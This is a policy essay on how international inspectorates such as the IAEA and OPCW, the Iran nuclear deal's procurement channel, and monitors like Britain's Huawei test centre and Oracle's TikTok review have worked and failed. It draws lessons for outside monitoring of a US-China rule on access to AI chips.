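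There were also only a few dozen such ceasefires in the half-century after 1945, and several involved the same pairs of enemies, such as India and Pakistan. The monitors vary a good deal. In a paper on civil wars, Fortna distinguishes observer missions, which are usually small and unarmed, from traditional peacekeeping with lightly armed troops. A result for peacekeeping in general is therefore weak evidence of what a few unarmed inspectors would achieve.

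Finally, Fortna measured whether war resumed, not whether the parties kept the terms. Korea counts as a success by her measure because the armistice has held for more than seventy years, but its ban on new weapons, the part most like a technology-access rule, lasted less than four years.

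## International inspectorates and the limits of their powers

The monitors in Korea and the Sinai each served one pair of enemies, whereas a standing inspectorate is a permanent organisation that checks the same rule in many countries. The best known, the IAEA, was founded in 1957 and had 178 member states in 2024. Most of its inspections follow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they were promised access to civilian nuclear technology, so the treaty is itself a kind of technology-access rule.

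### From a declaration to the Security Council

Safeguards work in six steps:

1. The government declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each plant that handles it.
2. Plant operators measure what arrives, leaves and stays, and the government passes the figures on.
3. Inspectors count items, weigh containers, take samples, and check the agency's seals and cameras.
4. The agency's staff judge whether the evidence fits the declaration, and the director general reports any problem to the Board of Governors.
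5. The Board, made up of 35 governments, votes on whether the country has broken its obligations.
6. The Board reports the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

The accounting in step 2 rests on a simple sum:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, takes in 8,000, ships 7,950 and ends with 120, leaving 30 kilograms unaccounted for. If the plant measures its flow to within about 1 per cent, the typical error is 80 kilograms, so a gap of 30 is very weak evidence of a real loss, even though the agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. If inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accusing an honest plant, they have a 95 per cent chance of catching a real loss only when it is at least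 about 3.3 times the typical error, or around 260 kilograms, which is enough for more than thirty bombs.

Balancing the accounts every month would let inspectors catch a sudden loss of 22 kilograms, since the monthly flow is about 670 kilograms and the typical error about 6.7. However, a plant with no diversion would have a 46 per cent chance of failing at least one of the twelve tests each year. Inspectors therefore rely on seals and cameras as well as accounting. Chips are easier to account for because an inspector can count 1,000 H200s exactly.

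Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can report that a figure is wrong or that officials kept them out of a building, but the agency's Board of Governors decides whether this amounts to non-compliance. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board doesn't have to prove that anyone diverted material. It can act if the agency is unable to verify that nobody did. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that 13 Board seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology and that member states elect the other 22. The agency cannot punish anyone itself.

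Two cases from the same period show how much discretion the Board has. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, raising its share of uranium-235, the type used in bombs. The Board expressed serious concern but made no formal finding. Iran had hidden a much larger programme for 18 years, and the director general set out its breaches in November 2003. The Board waited until September 2005 to find non-compliance and until February 2006 to report it to the Security Council, largely because European governments were negotiating with Tehran. Both decisions may have been sensible, but the technical evidence alone didn't determine them.

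### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it all in place. Meanwhile, thousands of people elsewhere on the site and at undeclared sites were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. The agency learned about most of this only after Iraq lost the Gulf War.

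The inspectors had checked the declaration correctly, but it was incomplete. Routine visits covered only agreed points in declared plants. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it did not usually make such requests and had no information pointing to a particular building.

In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement meant to help inspectors find undeclared work. A country that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, trade in listed equipment, and factories that make parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, which laboratories then check for microscopic particles of uranium.

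Inspectors' swabs can detect enriched uranium even after a building has been renovated. In 2003 Iran delayed a visit to a workshop in Tehran for months and renovated it, but the samples still contained highly enriched uranium particles. Their origin was harder to establish. Iran said they had come from abroad on second-hand centrifuge parts, and the International Atomic Energy Agency later found that most of the particles matched equipment from Pakistan. The swabs therefore exposed secret centrifuge work but did not show that Iran had made bomb material.

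The protocol is voluntary. About 140 countries have brought it into force, but some with significant nuclear industries have not, including Argentina and Brazil, which rely on their own inspectorate. The protocol also does not guarantee that inspectors will find everything. A government that hides a whole supply chain, from the mine to the centrifuge, may still succeed, but it has to conceal much more than Iraq did.

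### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea let inspectors in under a safeguards agreement in 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used fuel, once, in 1990. The inspectors tested the claim with a natural clock. Fresh plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into another element, americium, every 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium and resets the clock. After t years, the amount of americium relative to the remaining plutonium-241 is:

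ratio = 2^(t ÷ 14.3) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5 per cent one year after plutonium is separated, 10 per cent after two years and 16 per cent after three. A single batch should give a single age, but the North Korean samples indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, so the country's declaration was false. Inspectors could not tell from the samples how much plutonium was missing. It might have been grams, or enough for one or two bombs.

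In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites that probably held waste from the earlier work. North Korea called them military sites, refused, and announced that it would leave the treaty. In April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions; China, which has a veto, preferred negotiation.

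A deal with the United States in October 1994 froze North Korea's plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Inspectors stayed at the frozen reactor and monitored about 8,000 used fuel rods kept under seal. The deal collapsed in 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of having a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, extracted plutonium from the rods and tested a bomb in October 2006.

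Detection worked very well, within months of the first visit. The freeze then held for eight years, which was valuable, but North Korea accepted it for the oil and the reactors rather than because of the Board's finding.

### Iraq after the Gulf War

The Security Council gave inspectors much stronger powers in defeated Iraq. Its ceasefire resolution of April 1991 set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to remove Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Inspectors could go anywhere, and the sanctions on Iraq would last until the inspectors were satisfied.

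UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent. It also detected a biological weapons programme by tracing Iraq's purchases. Foreign suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Confronted with the figures, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, and inspectors had the main factory blown up the next year.

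Iraq had also secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 and kept poor records. Inspectors couldn't tell whether missing weapons had been destroyed or hidden, so Iraq got no credit for disarming. The draft clause on chips guards against this by requiring each site to keep its failed chips for inspectors to count.

UNSCOM borrowed most of its experts from governments and needed their intelligence to find hidden sites. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work as cover for eavesdropping on Iraqi military communications. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, later said that the United States and other countries had pressed for information on Saddam's movements, which had nothing to do with disarmament. UNSCOM's inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed the country, and the Iraqis never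 let UNSCOM back in.

The spying was only one cause of the breakdown, since Iraq had plenty of other reasons to obstruct. But it made Iraq's complaint true, which weakened support for UNSCOM in the Security Council, where Russia, China and France already wanted to ease the sanctions. The commission that replaced UNSCOM employed its inspectors directly. It accepted tips from governments but said it would pass no intelligence back.

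The new inspectors made more than 700 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The IAEA reported that it had no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies still invaded, and their own search afterwards found no stockpiles either. The inspectors were right, but their findings did not prevent the war because the governments deciding on it had stopped relying on them.

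### The monitoring in the 2015 Iran deal

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015 is the closest precedent for a negotiated rule on access to technology. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear work, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany lifted sanctions. For 15 years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Power reactors need uranium enriched to a few per cent, while a bomb typically needs it enriched to about 90 per cent.

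Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, inspectors could for 25 years track the country's uranium from the mine onward, and for 20 years monitor its production of key centrifuge parts. Instruments at the enrichment plants continuously measured the enrichment level. A secret plant would have needed both secret uranium and secret centrifuges, so Iran would have had to evade several checks at once. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol.

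If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, the two sides had 14 days to settle the matter. A Joint Commission of the seven countries and the European Union then had seven days to vote, and Iran had three days to carry out the decision. Five of the eight votes were enough, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block a visit or force a tie like those in the Korean commission.

Critics said that a 24-day delay gave Iran time to clean up. Supporters answered that uranium traces last for years, as the case of the renovated workshop in Tehran shows. The critics' argument is stronger for work that involves no uranium, such as computer modelling of a warhead. Calculations on an AI chip leave no physical traces either, so a similar delay would weaken a rule on how a data centre uses its chips much more.

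### An approved route for dual-use goods

The deal also created a procurement channel, through which Iran could legally buy listed nuclear and dual-use goods. This part resembles a rule on chips most closely, since the same carbon fibre can go into a car part or a centrifuge. The Procurement Working Group's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017) sets out the procedure:

1. The exporter's government sends a proposal to the Security Council, naming the item, the buyer, the use and the address where the buyer will use it. An Iranian ministry or the country's atomic energy organisation certifies the use.
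2. The exporter's government confirms that it has a right to check the use and location in Iran, and is able to exercise that right.
3. A working group of the deal's members, including Iran, has 20 working days to make a recommendation, or 30 if it needs them. Approval requires consensus.
4. If the group recommends refusal, two members can send the case to the Joint Commission, which has ten more working days.
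5. The Security Council decides within five working days.

Some of the most sensitive work, including changes to the underground enrichment site at Fordow and the rebuilding of a reactor at Arak, was exempt from review and needed only a notification. Albright and Stricker, in *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel*, blame Russia and China for these exemptions. The two countries were doing the work, so the exemptions covered their own exports.

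The first 16 proposals, up to mid-2017, covered goods such as machine tools, carbon fibre and a pump. Six were for Iran's car industry, and about two-thirds of all the proposals came from Germany. Albright and Stricker warned that Iran had previously used car, oil and even dental companies as fronts. Officials told them that each agency in a member government typically had one to five days to examine a proposal. Albright and Stricker found no reports of any country checking how an Iranian buyer had used the goods. Both are critics of the channel, and a confidential process might not reveal every check, but the right to verify seems to have gone largely unused. Only the supplying country had that right for dual-use goods, and a supplier has little reason to look for violations by its own customer.

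By December 2024 five countries had submitted 52 proposals, of which the Security Council had approved 37 and rejected five, and the exporters' governments had withdrawn ten (Frazier 2024, *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator*). Decisions took 50 calendar days on average, which is quick for a process involving so many governments. But the caseload was tiny compared with the thousands of dual-use licences that the US Commerce Department alone approves each year. A channel like this could review a few large chip orders a year, or set terms for a listed data centre, but it could not examine every server.

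### The withdrawal and the snapback

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. His administration objected that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its role in regional conflicts, and that the nuclear limits did not go far enough.

The procurement channel stayed open but fell out of use. A half-yearly report published by the UN Security Council (2018) recorded 13 proposals reviewed by the working group. The next report, reproduced by Iran Watch, lists five new ones. The Joint Commission (2025) reported that the group met five times between December 2024 and May 2025 with no proposals to review. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)* pointed out that American sanctions made much of the trade in the channel punishable.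 Security Council approval was therefore useful only while every powerful member honoured it. A German toolmaker with American customers, for example, would hardly risk losing them for one sale in Iran, even if the Council had approved it.

Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to exceed them. In 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, and it later removed the monitoring equipment installed for the deal. The IAEA said that it had lost track of Iran's production of centrifuges and some materials. Iran also barred several experienced inspectors. According to Frazier, the agency complained that this seriously affected its work but conceded that the safeguards agreement allows Iran to reject individual inspectors.

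Each side called its own steps a remedy for the other's breach. Iran cited the American withdrawal and Europe's failure to lift sanctions, while Britain, France and Germany cited Iran's enrichment. Both sides relied on paragraph 36 of the deal, which lets a party stop meeting its commitments if a complaint about serious non-performance goes unresolved. No independent body could decide whose breach came first or whether it justified the other side's response.

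The strongest penalty in the Iran nuclear deal was snapback, the automatic return of UN sanctions. Normally a permanent member of the Security Council can veto new sanctions, so Russia or China could have protected Iran. Under snapback, once a member of the deal complained of serious non-performance, sanctions would return in 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but most of the Council held that it no longer could because it had left the deal.

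The E3 complained on 28 August 2025. Davenport's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025) reports that only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted on 19 September to keep the sanctions lifted. Nine members voted against, and six earlier resolutions came back into force on 28 September, according to the E3's *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025). The E3's power to use snapback was due to lapse on 18 October. They had offered to postpone that date if Iran resumed talks with Washington, cooperated with inspectors and dealt with its enriched uranium, but the two sides never agreed. The deadline gave the Europeans a strong reason to use snapback before it lapsed, however the talks were going.

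Nobody could block the return of the UN sanctions on Iran, but the snapback clause that restored them automatically can't make other governments enforce them. China and Russia, which call the snapback invalid and say the sanctions do not bind them, have obstructed enforcement. The UN committee that should oversee the sanctions held no meetings in its first eight months or so, and the two countries opposed the experts proposed to investigate violations, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). In September 2026 the committee still had no chair and no expert panel, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Western countries apply their own sanctions, so Iran still faces consequences.

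### Inspectors in Iran in late 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance, its first such finding since 2005. Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) notes that Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The United States joined the attacks later that month. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, complaining that the agency had not condemned the attacks. It agreed to new inspection arrangements that September but suspended them after the snapback of UN sanctions. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

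Inspections seemed likely to resume for a while in the summer. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that they would go ahead after Washington and Tehran signed an outline agreement to end the war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), but they did not. On 9 September, fifteen months after the finding, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The formal ground was Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, an issue that predated the bombing, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

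By 19 November inspectors had still not entered any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Their only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The IAEA lacks evidence about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which inspectors should normally verify every month. This stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency counts 25 kilograms in this form as roughly enough for one bomb, so the stock could yield about ten bombs after further enrichment. The agency also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told it about in June 2025.

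Iran says it will let inspections resume once conditions permit, but not while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites. It has also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme and asked for assurances that the agency's information will stay confidential, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The United States and the E3 call this stonewalling and say that no technical obstacle prevents a visit.

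Iran's fear is reasonable, because an attacker could use an inspector's report on the uranium's location to choose targets. This is Coe and Vaynman's security requirement in an extreme form. Yet a government secretly preparing a bomb would give the same reason for refusing. The strikes clearly set the programme back, since they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working, but they also left outsiders knowing less about the uranium than before.

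### Chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces a 1997 treaty that bans all chemical weapons in its 193 member states. Its main success is the destruction of the roughly 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents that members declared. Inspectors stayed at the destruction plants to watch the work. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, both well past the final deadline of 2012. Other members tolerated the delays, probably because both governments were plainly spending large sums to comply.

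The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a stronger tool for investigating suspected cheating than the IAEA has. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. It may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. Three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council can block an abusive request, but only within 12 hours. The accused state may conceal secrets unrelated to chemical weapons and can take up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let it into the site.

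No country has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and if the inspectors found nothing, the accused could present that as proof of innocence. The accused might also demand an inspection in return. The right to demand one may still deter violations, but after nearly thirty years without its use, a cheat has good reason to doubt that anyone will invoke it. An agreement on chips could avoid this problem by requiring a few short-notice visits every year, so that no government has to make an accusation to trigger an inspection.

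Syria was the hardest test for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. Within a year, despite a civil war, Syria had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But its declaration was incomplete, and its forces continued to use chlorine and sarin.

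A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for several chemical attacks, including one with sarin in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. OPCW members, none of which has a veto in that organisation, responded in 2018 by voting to let it name attackers itself. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for using chemical weapons. After the government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors look for what it had hidden. The OPCW suspected that more than a hundred sites might have had a role in the chemical weapons programme, several times the number Syria had declared.

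### Detection, deterrence and compulsion

Inspectors are good at protecting declared material. No public evidence shows a government secretly building a bomb from nuclear material that the IAEA was monitoring. Iraq worked in undeclared buildings, and North Korea expelled the inspectors before it touched the sealed rods. Safeguards seem to push a government determined to cheat towards either building a second, hidden supply, which costs more, or breaking openly with the agreement, which warns other countries.

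It is harder to establish how many governments inspections have deterred, since most of the countries that accept them may never have wanted a bomb. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which has no inspectors, offers a rough comparison. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union signed it and ran a huge secret weapons programme, which the treaty's members failed to detect until defectors exposed it. Biological work is also easier to hide than uranium enrichment, so the lack of inspectors explains only part of the difference. Iraq in the 1990s is better evidence that inspections can make a hostile government give up weapons, but those inspections were accompanied by heavy sanctions and occasional bombing.

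None of these inspectorates could force its way into a building. Something else persuaded each government to open the door:

| Country | What got inspectors in | What later limited them |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Defeat in war, and sanctions | Obstruction, the spying scandal and the bombing of 1998 |
| North Korea, 1994 | Fuel oil and the promise of reactors | Expulsion when the deal collapsed |
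| Syria, 2013 | The threat of American strikes | A false declaration and Russia's veto |
| Iran, 2016 | Relief from sanctions | The American withdrawal, Iran's retaliation and the strikes of 2025 and 2026 |

Iklé's question about what follows detection applies to all four, and it would be harder to answer for a chip agreement. The United States and China both have vetoes in the Security Council, so either could block action on a report against it. An inspectorate's findings would matter only if they triggered penalties that the two governments control themselves, such as withholding chips or magnets. Their conduct over Iran isn't reassuring. The United States left a deal that inspectors said Iran was keeping, and China refuses to recognise a penalty it voted to create in 2015.

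## Choosing an outside body and writing its mandate

The draft clause on AI chips leaves the decision about a breach to an outside body that both governments have accepted. Ruling on breaches is only one of the jobs an outsider could do. If the Shanghai hospital can't find forty of its chips, there are at least seven:

| Job | What the outsider would do about the forty chips | What it needs most |
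|---|---|---|
| Test | Confirm that the remaining chips are the model named on the licence | Laboratory skill |
| Inspect | Count the chips at the hospital | Permission to enter |
| Publish | Report the count to both governments or to everyone | A right to report without anyone's approval |
| Mediate | Carry offers and explanations between Washington and Beijing | The confidence of whoever is listening |
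| Adjudicate | Rule on whether the shortage is a breach | A loser willing to accept the ruling |
| Hold | Keep the hospital's deposit, or secrets such as chip designs | Protection from seizure and spying |
| Guarantee | Punish a side that ignores the ruling | Power over both sides |

One body need not do all of these jobs, and some of them conflict. Suppose a Chinese official tells a mediator in confidence that an army laboratory took the chips and that Beijing would like to return them quietly. The mediator can use that to settle the matter, but the official would never tell an inspector, who would have to report it. Counting also conflicts with ruling, because both governments will lobby the people who count if those people also decide the penalty. A bank can hold a deposit without knowing anything about chips, so using one leaves one less place to steal secrets from.

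The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran divided the work in roughly this way, between the IAEA, a commission of the deal's members and the Security Council. The drawback is that every handover takes time and needs a deadline. No outside body is a candidate for the last job in the table, carrying out the penalties, so the United States and China would have to do it themselves.

### When a government believes a mediator

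The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that a neutral mediator who simply wants peace has trouble getting anyone to believe bad news, although people usually assume that a mediator should be neutral.

For example, suppose Washington values monthly inspections at 10, twice-yearly inspections at 6 and no deal at 0. Beijing would certainly accept two visits a year but might walk away from twelve. Washington should therefore insist on monthly visits only if it thinks Beijing is more than 60 per cent likely to accept them. A mediator with good but imperfect information then says that Beijing will never accept monthly visits. If the mediator cares only about getting a signature, Washington learns nothing from this, because asking for less is always safer and the mediator would say the same thing whatever it had heard. Washington can believe a mediator who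 also wants strict inspections, because that mediator would give up on them only for a good reason.

In June 1999 Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, accepted NATO's terms over Kosovo after an envoy from Russia, his most important supporter, presented them in Belgrade with Finland's president. Eleven weeks of bombing also strongly influenced his decision, but the message was more convincing from a Russian than it would have been from an American.

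Kydd's later paper, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), concerns a different message, that the other side will keep its word. Bias makes a mediator less credible here, because a friend of Beijing would vouch for Beijing whether or not it could be trusted. So a government may need a friend to tell it to lower its demands and a more even-handed mediator to tell it that the other side is complying.

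The same reasoning applies to inspectors who badly want the agreement to survive. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a site is cheating, and that these inspectors report a breach at half of the sites that cheat and at 1 per cent of those that don't. When they report a breach, it is real about 85 per cent of the time. But when they report none, the chance that the site is cheating falls only from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent.

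### Kupchan and Triolo's inspectorate for technology

The fullest plan for an outside body to police technology-access rules between the United States and China came from Kupchan and Triolo in 2019, when both worked at the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group. They published a short version, *A third party solution to US-China tech war?* (2019), in The Straits Times soon after Washington restricted Huawei, and a longer one in The China Project that autumn.

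One proposal called for a coalition of states and companies to start with a forum, perhaps led by the United Nations with European Union backing, that would agree on norms. States would not link AI to weapons or use quantum computers to break each other's encryption. They would also reduce the theft of commercial secrets, discuss the human rights problems that facial recognition and big data raise, and agree on a narrow definition of when a technology affects national security.

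Two tools would help with foreign equipment in sensitive networks. Experts at evaluation centres, like those in Britain and Germany, would keep examining products for weaknesses and backdoors. A company that failed a test of trustworthiness or transparency might have to put a large deposit in escrow before it could supply national infrastructure.

Once states agreed on norms, they would create an institution to enforce them, in one of three forms:

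| Form | Joining and deciding | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Informal coalition | Voluntary membership and compliance | Workshops, shared norms and best practices |
| Organisation like ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc | States choose whether to join and decide by consensus | Only what every member accepts |
| Agency like the IAEA | A UN-led coalition presses all states to join, and members vote | Binding norms, inspections and sanctions |

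Kupchan and Triolo thought the third form was perhaps the best, and it was the only one their first article had offered. International experts with diplomatic status would inspect suspect sites run by governments or companies if there was "compelling evidence" of a violation.

They conceded that China might see the body as infringing its sovereignty, though after meeting officials and academics in Beijing they expected China to agree eventually. They also conceded that the Trump administration would instinctively oppose any new institution, that the agency would need generous funding and cooperation from companies, and that finding a hidden backdoor in a 5G base station is very different from detecting weapons-grade uranium.

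That last concession weakens the deposit scheme in particular. If a backdoor in a national phone network is worth $1 billion to a spy agency and testers have a one in twenty chance of finding it, the deposit has to be at least $20 billion to deter cheating. The company would also be risking its money for its government's benefit, and the government could secretly reimburse the company. Deposits suit things that inspectors can count, such as H200 chips.

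The requirement for compelling evidence would probably leave the inspections as unused as challenge inspections of chemical sites, and for the same reasons.

The larger problem is that either power can refuse to comply. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States for supporting rebels in Nicaragua, and Washington rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal ruled against most of China's claims in the South China Sea, and Beijing declared the ruling null and void. If the new agency decided by vote, the losing government could ignore the decision in the same way, and a consensus rule would let either government block decisions from inside. Kupchan and Triolo's answer is international pressure, but it did not change either government's mind in those cases.

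Triolo has more recently proposed, with Qian, a board that the two governments would run themselves, which seems closer to what they might accept. The evaluation centres are the part of the 2019 plan most worth keeping, since a country can require them of foreign suppliers without anyone else's approval.

In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) applies a similar idea to AI models. A neutral technical body would write standards covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would test every model against them, including free Chinese ones. American sites that distribute models would host only those with a certificate. This would be fairly easy to enforce because the hosts are in the United States. But someone would still have to choose the auditors, and MacCarthy suggests that China might "piggy-back off the US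 system", which Beijing is unlikely to consider neutral.

### What Britain learned from testing Huawei

Huawei owned the British centre that tested its equipment, so Britain controlled nearly everything else about it. Permanent employees among the centre's staff of about forty needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior managers. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had the final say on which products to test. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year at the government's expense. The head of the NCSC chaired the oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could settle any disagreement.

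The testers were good at finding faults. In 2018 they completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to telecom operators, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). Yet the board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long run. It repeated the phrase in its sixth report, quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *UK’s cyber centre says Huawei fails to address vulnerabilities*.

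The reason was partly technical. Engineers write source code, which people can read, and a build process turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that runs in a base station. The centre examined the source code, but the phone networks ran the binary. To check that the two matched, the testers had to build the product themselves and get an equivalent file. Huawei's build process made this very hard. Some of its tools could produce different results from the same input, and the computers used for builds still contained remnants of earlier builds. By 2018 Huawei had a repeatable build for one product, but no British operator could install that version. So even if the testers found the source code well written, the networks might have been running something different.

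A matching binary would have confirmed that they were reading the right code but, as the board noted, not that the code was safe. A test of this year's software also can't rule out a harmful update next year, and the target was to test each relevant product only once every two years.

The NCSC thought the defects came from poor engineering, not interference by the Chinese state, and that any attacker could exploit them. This doesn't settle the political question, because a deliberate backdoor can look exactly like a careless mistake.

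The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* describes progress on particular faults. Eight builds passed the matching test during 2020, and Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported. But the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

Huawei's ownership of the centre also caused some friction. In 2020 Huawei delivered six of nine pieces of hardware late, and auditors had made similar complaints in earlier years. A letter that gave the centre's director authority over money and staff lapsed that December, and Huawei was slow to replace it. A contractual problem limited the NCSC's choice of what to test. The board concluded that none of this had damaged the work so far. That seems fair, although a company that wanted to obstruct its tester would probably start with small delays like these.

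American sanctions did more harm. In May 2019 Washington put Huawei's British subsidiary, which included the centre, on its Entity List. The centre could keep running only by moving into a new company, which it did in November 2020. By then a further change in American export rules had made the NCSC doubt that it could still vouch for some future products, and it had advised operators to stop buying them. A decision in a third country can therefore take away most of a monitor's work, even if the monitor does its job well.

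### TikTok and Oracle

The United States has tried something similar with a private company as the monitor. In 2021 and 2022, TikTok negotiated with American officials over a plan called Project Texas. Oracle, an American software company, would store Americans' data, run the app on its own computers and inspect the source code, with a first review within 180 days. A new TikTok subsidiary with government-approved managers would handle Americans' data. The government could order a temporary shutdown if, for example, the app ran code that Oracle had not reviewed.

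Officials rejected the plan because some data would still have gone to China and executives at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, would still have directed the American business. They also doubted that Oracle could review the code adequately, and thought that even if it checked every line, China could exert influence through commercial features that a code review would not catch. They saw no way to monitor compliance well enough to deter cheating. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, accepted this reasoning when it upheld the law that forced a sale. The government had acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had manipulated what Americans saw on TikTok.

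The joint venture that took over the American app in January 2026 largely follows Project Texas, differing mainly in ownership, according to Fortune (2026). So (2026) reports in *TikTok launches joint venture to maintain US operations* that both governments approved the deal. Oracle and two other investors own 15 per cent each and ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. The 2024 law treats an app as under foreign control if owners from a country such as China hold at least 20 per cent, so ByteDance has stayed just below the limit, much as Nvidia did with its chips.

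Oracle now stores the data, helps to review the code, owns part of the business and has an executive on its board. If Oracle's reviewers found a serious problem, reporting it would lower the value of the company's investment. Outside experts will also audit the security programme, which helps, but the venture presumably hires them. TikTok's global business still manages advertising, marketing and online shopping in the United States, which may well be among the commercial features that worried officials before.

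The White House is satisfied all the same, and in August 2026 it ended the ban on TikTok on federal devices, citing the new ownership (PYMNTS, *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership*, 2026). Critics in the United States and China drew much the same conclusion from this. Masnick, Bode and Gellis pointed out in *Bytedance stories* that ByteDance still has its stake and that people are using the same app as before. Experts cited in *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, said the restrictions had depended largely on ownership and geopolitics.

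Congress is less satisfied. Rozen (2026) reported in *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House* that the venture's security chief was due to answer questions from a House committee in September. According to Kommersant's *The Information* (2026), the company later withdrew from a session, and a round table is now due on 15 December.

Technical safeguards did not reassure the American government in 2022, but it accepted much the same ones in 2026. Officials cared more about who controlled the company than about how much a monitor could see. China would probably take the same view of an American-owned monitor in a Shanghai hospital.

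### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. Ordinary spying on governments was still allowed. According to McConnell's *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?*, each side would answer the other's requests for help with hacking that came from its own territory. Senior officials would meet to review how quickly and how well the two sides had responded, and there would be a hotline, but no outsider had any role in the arrangement.

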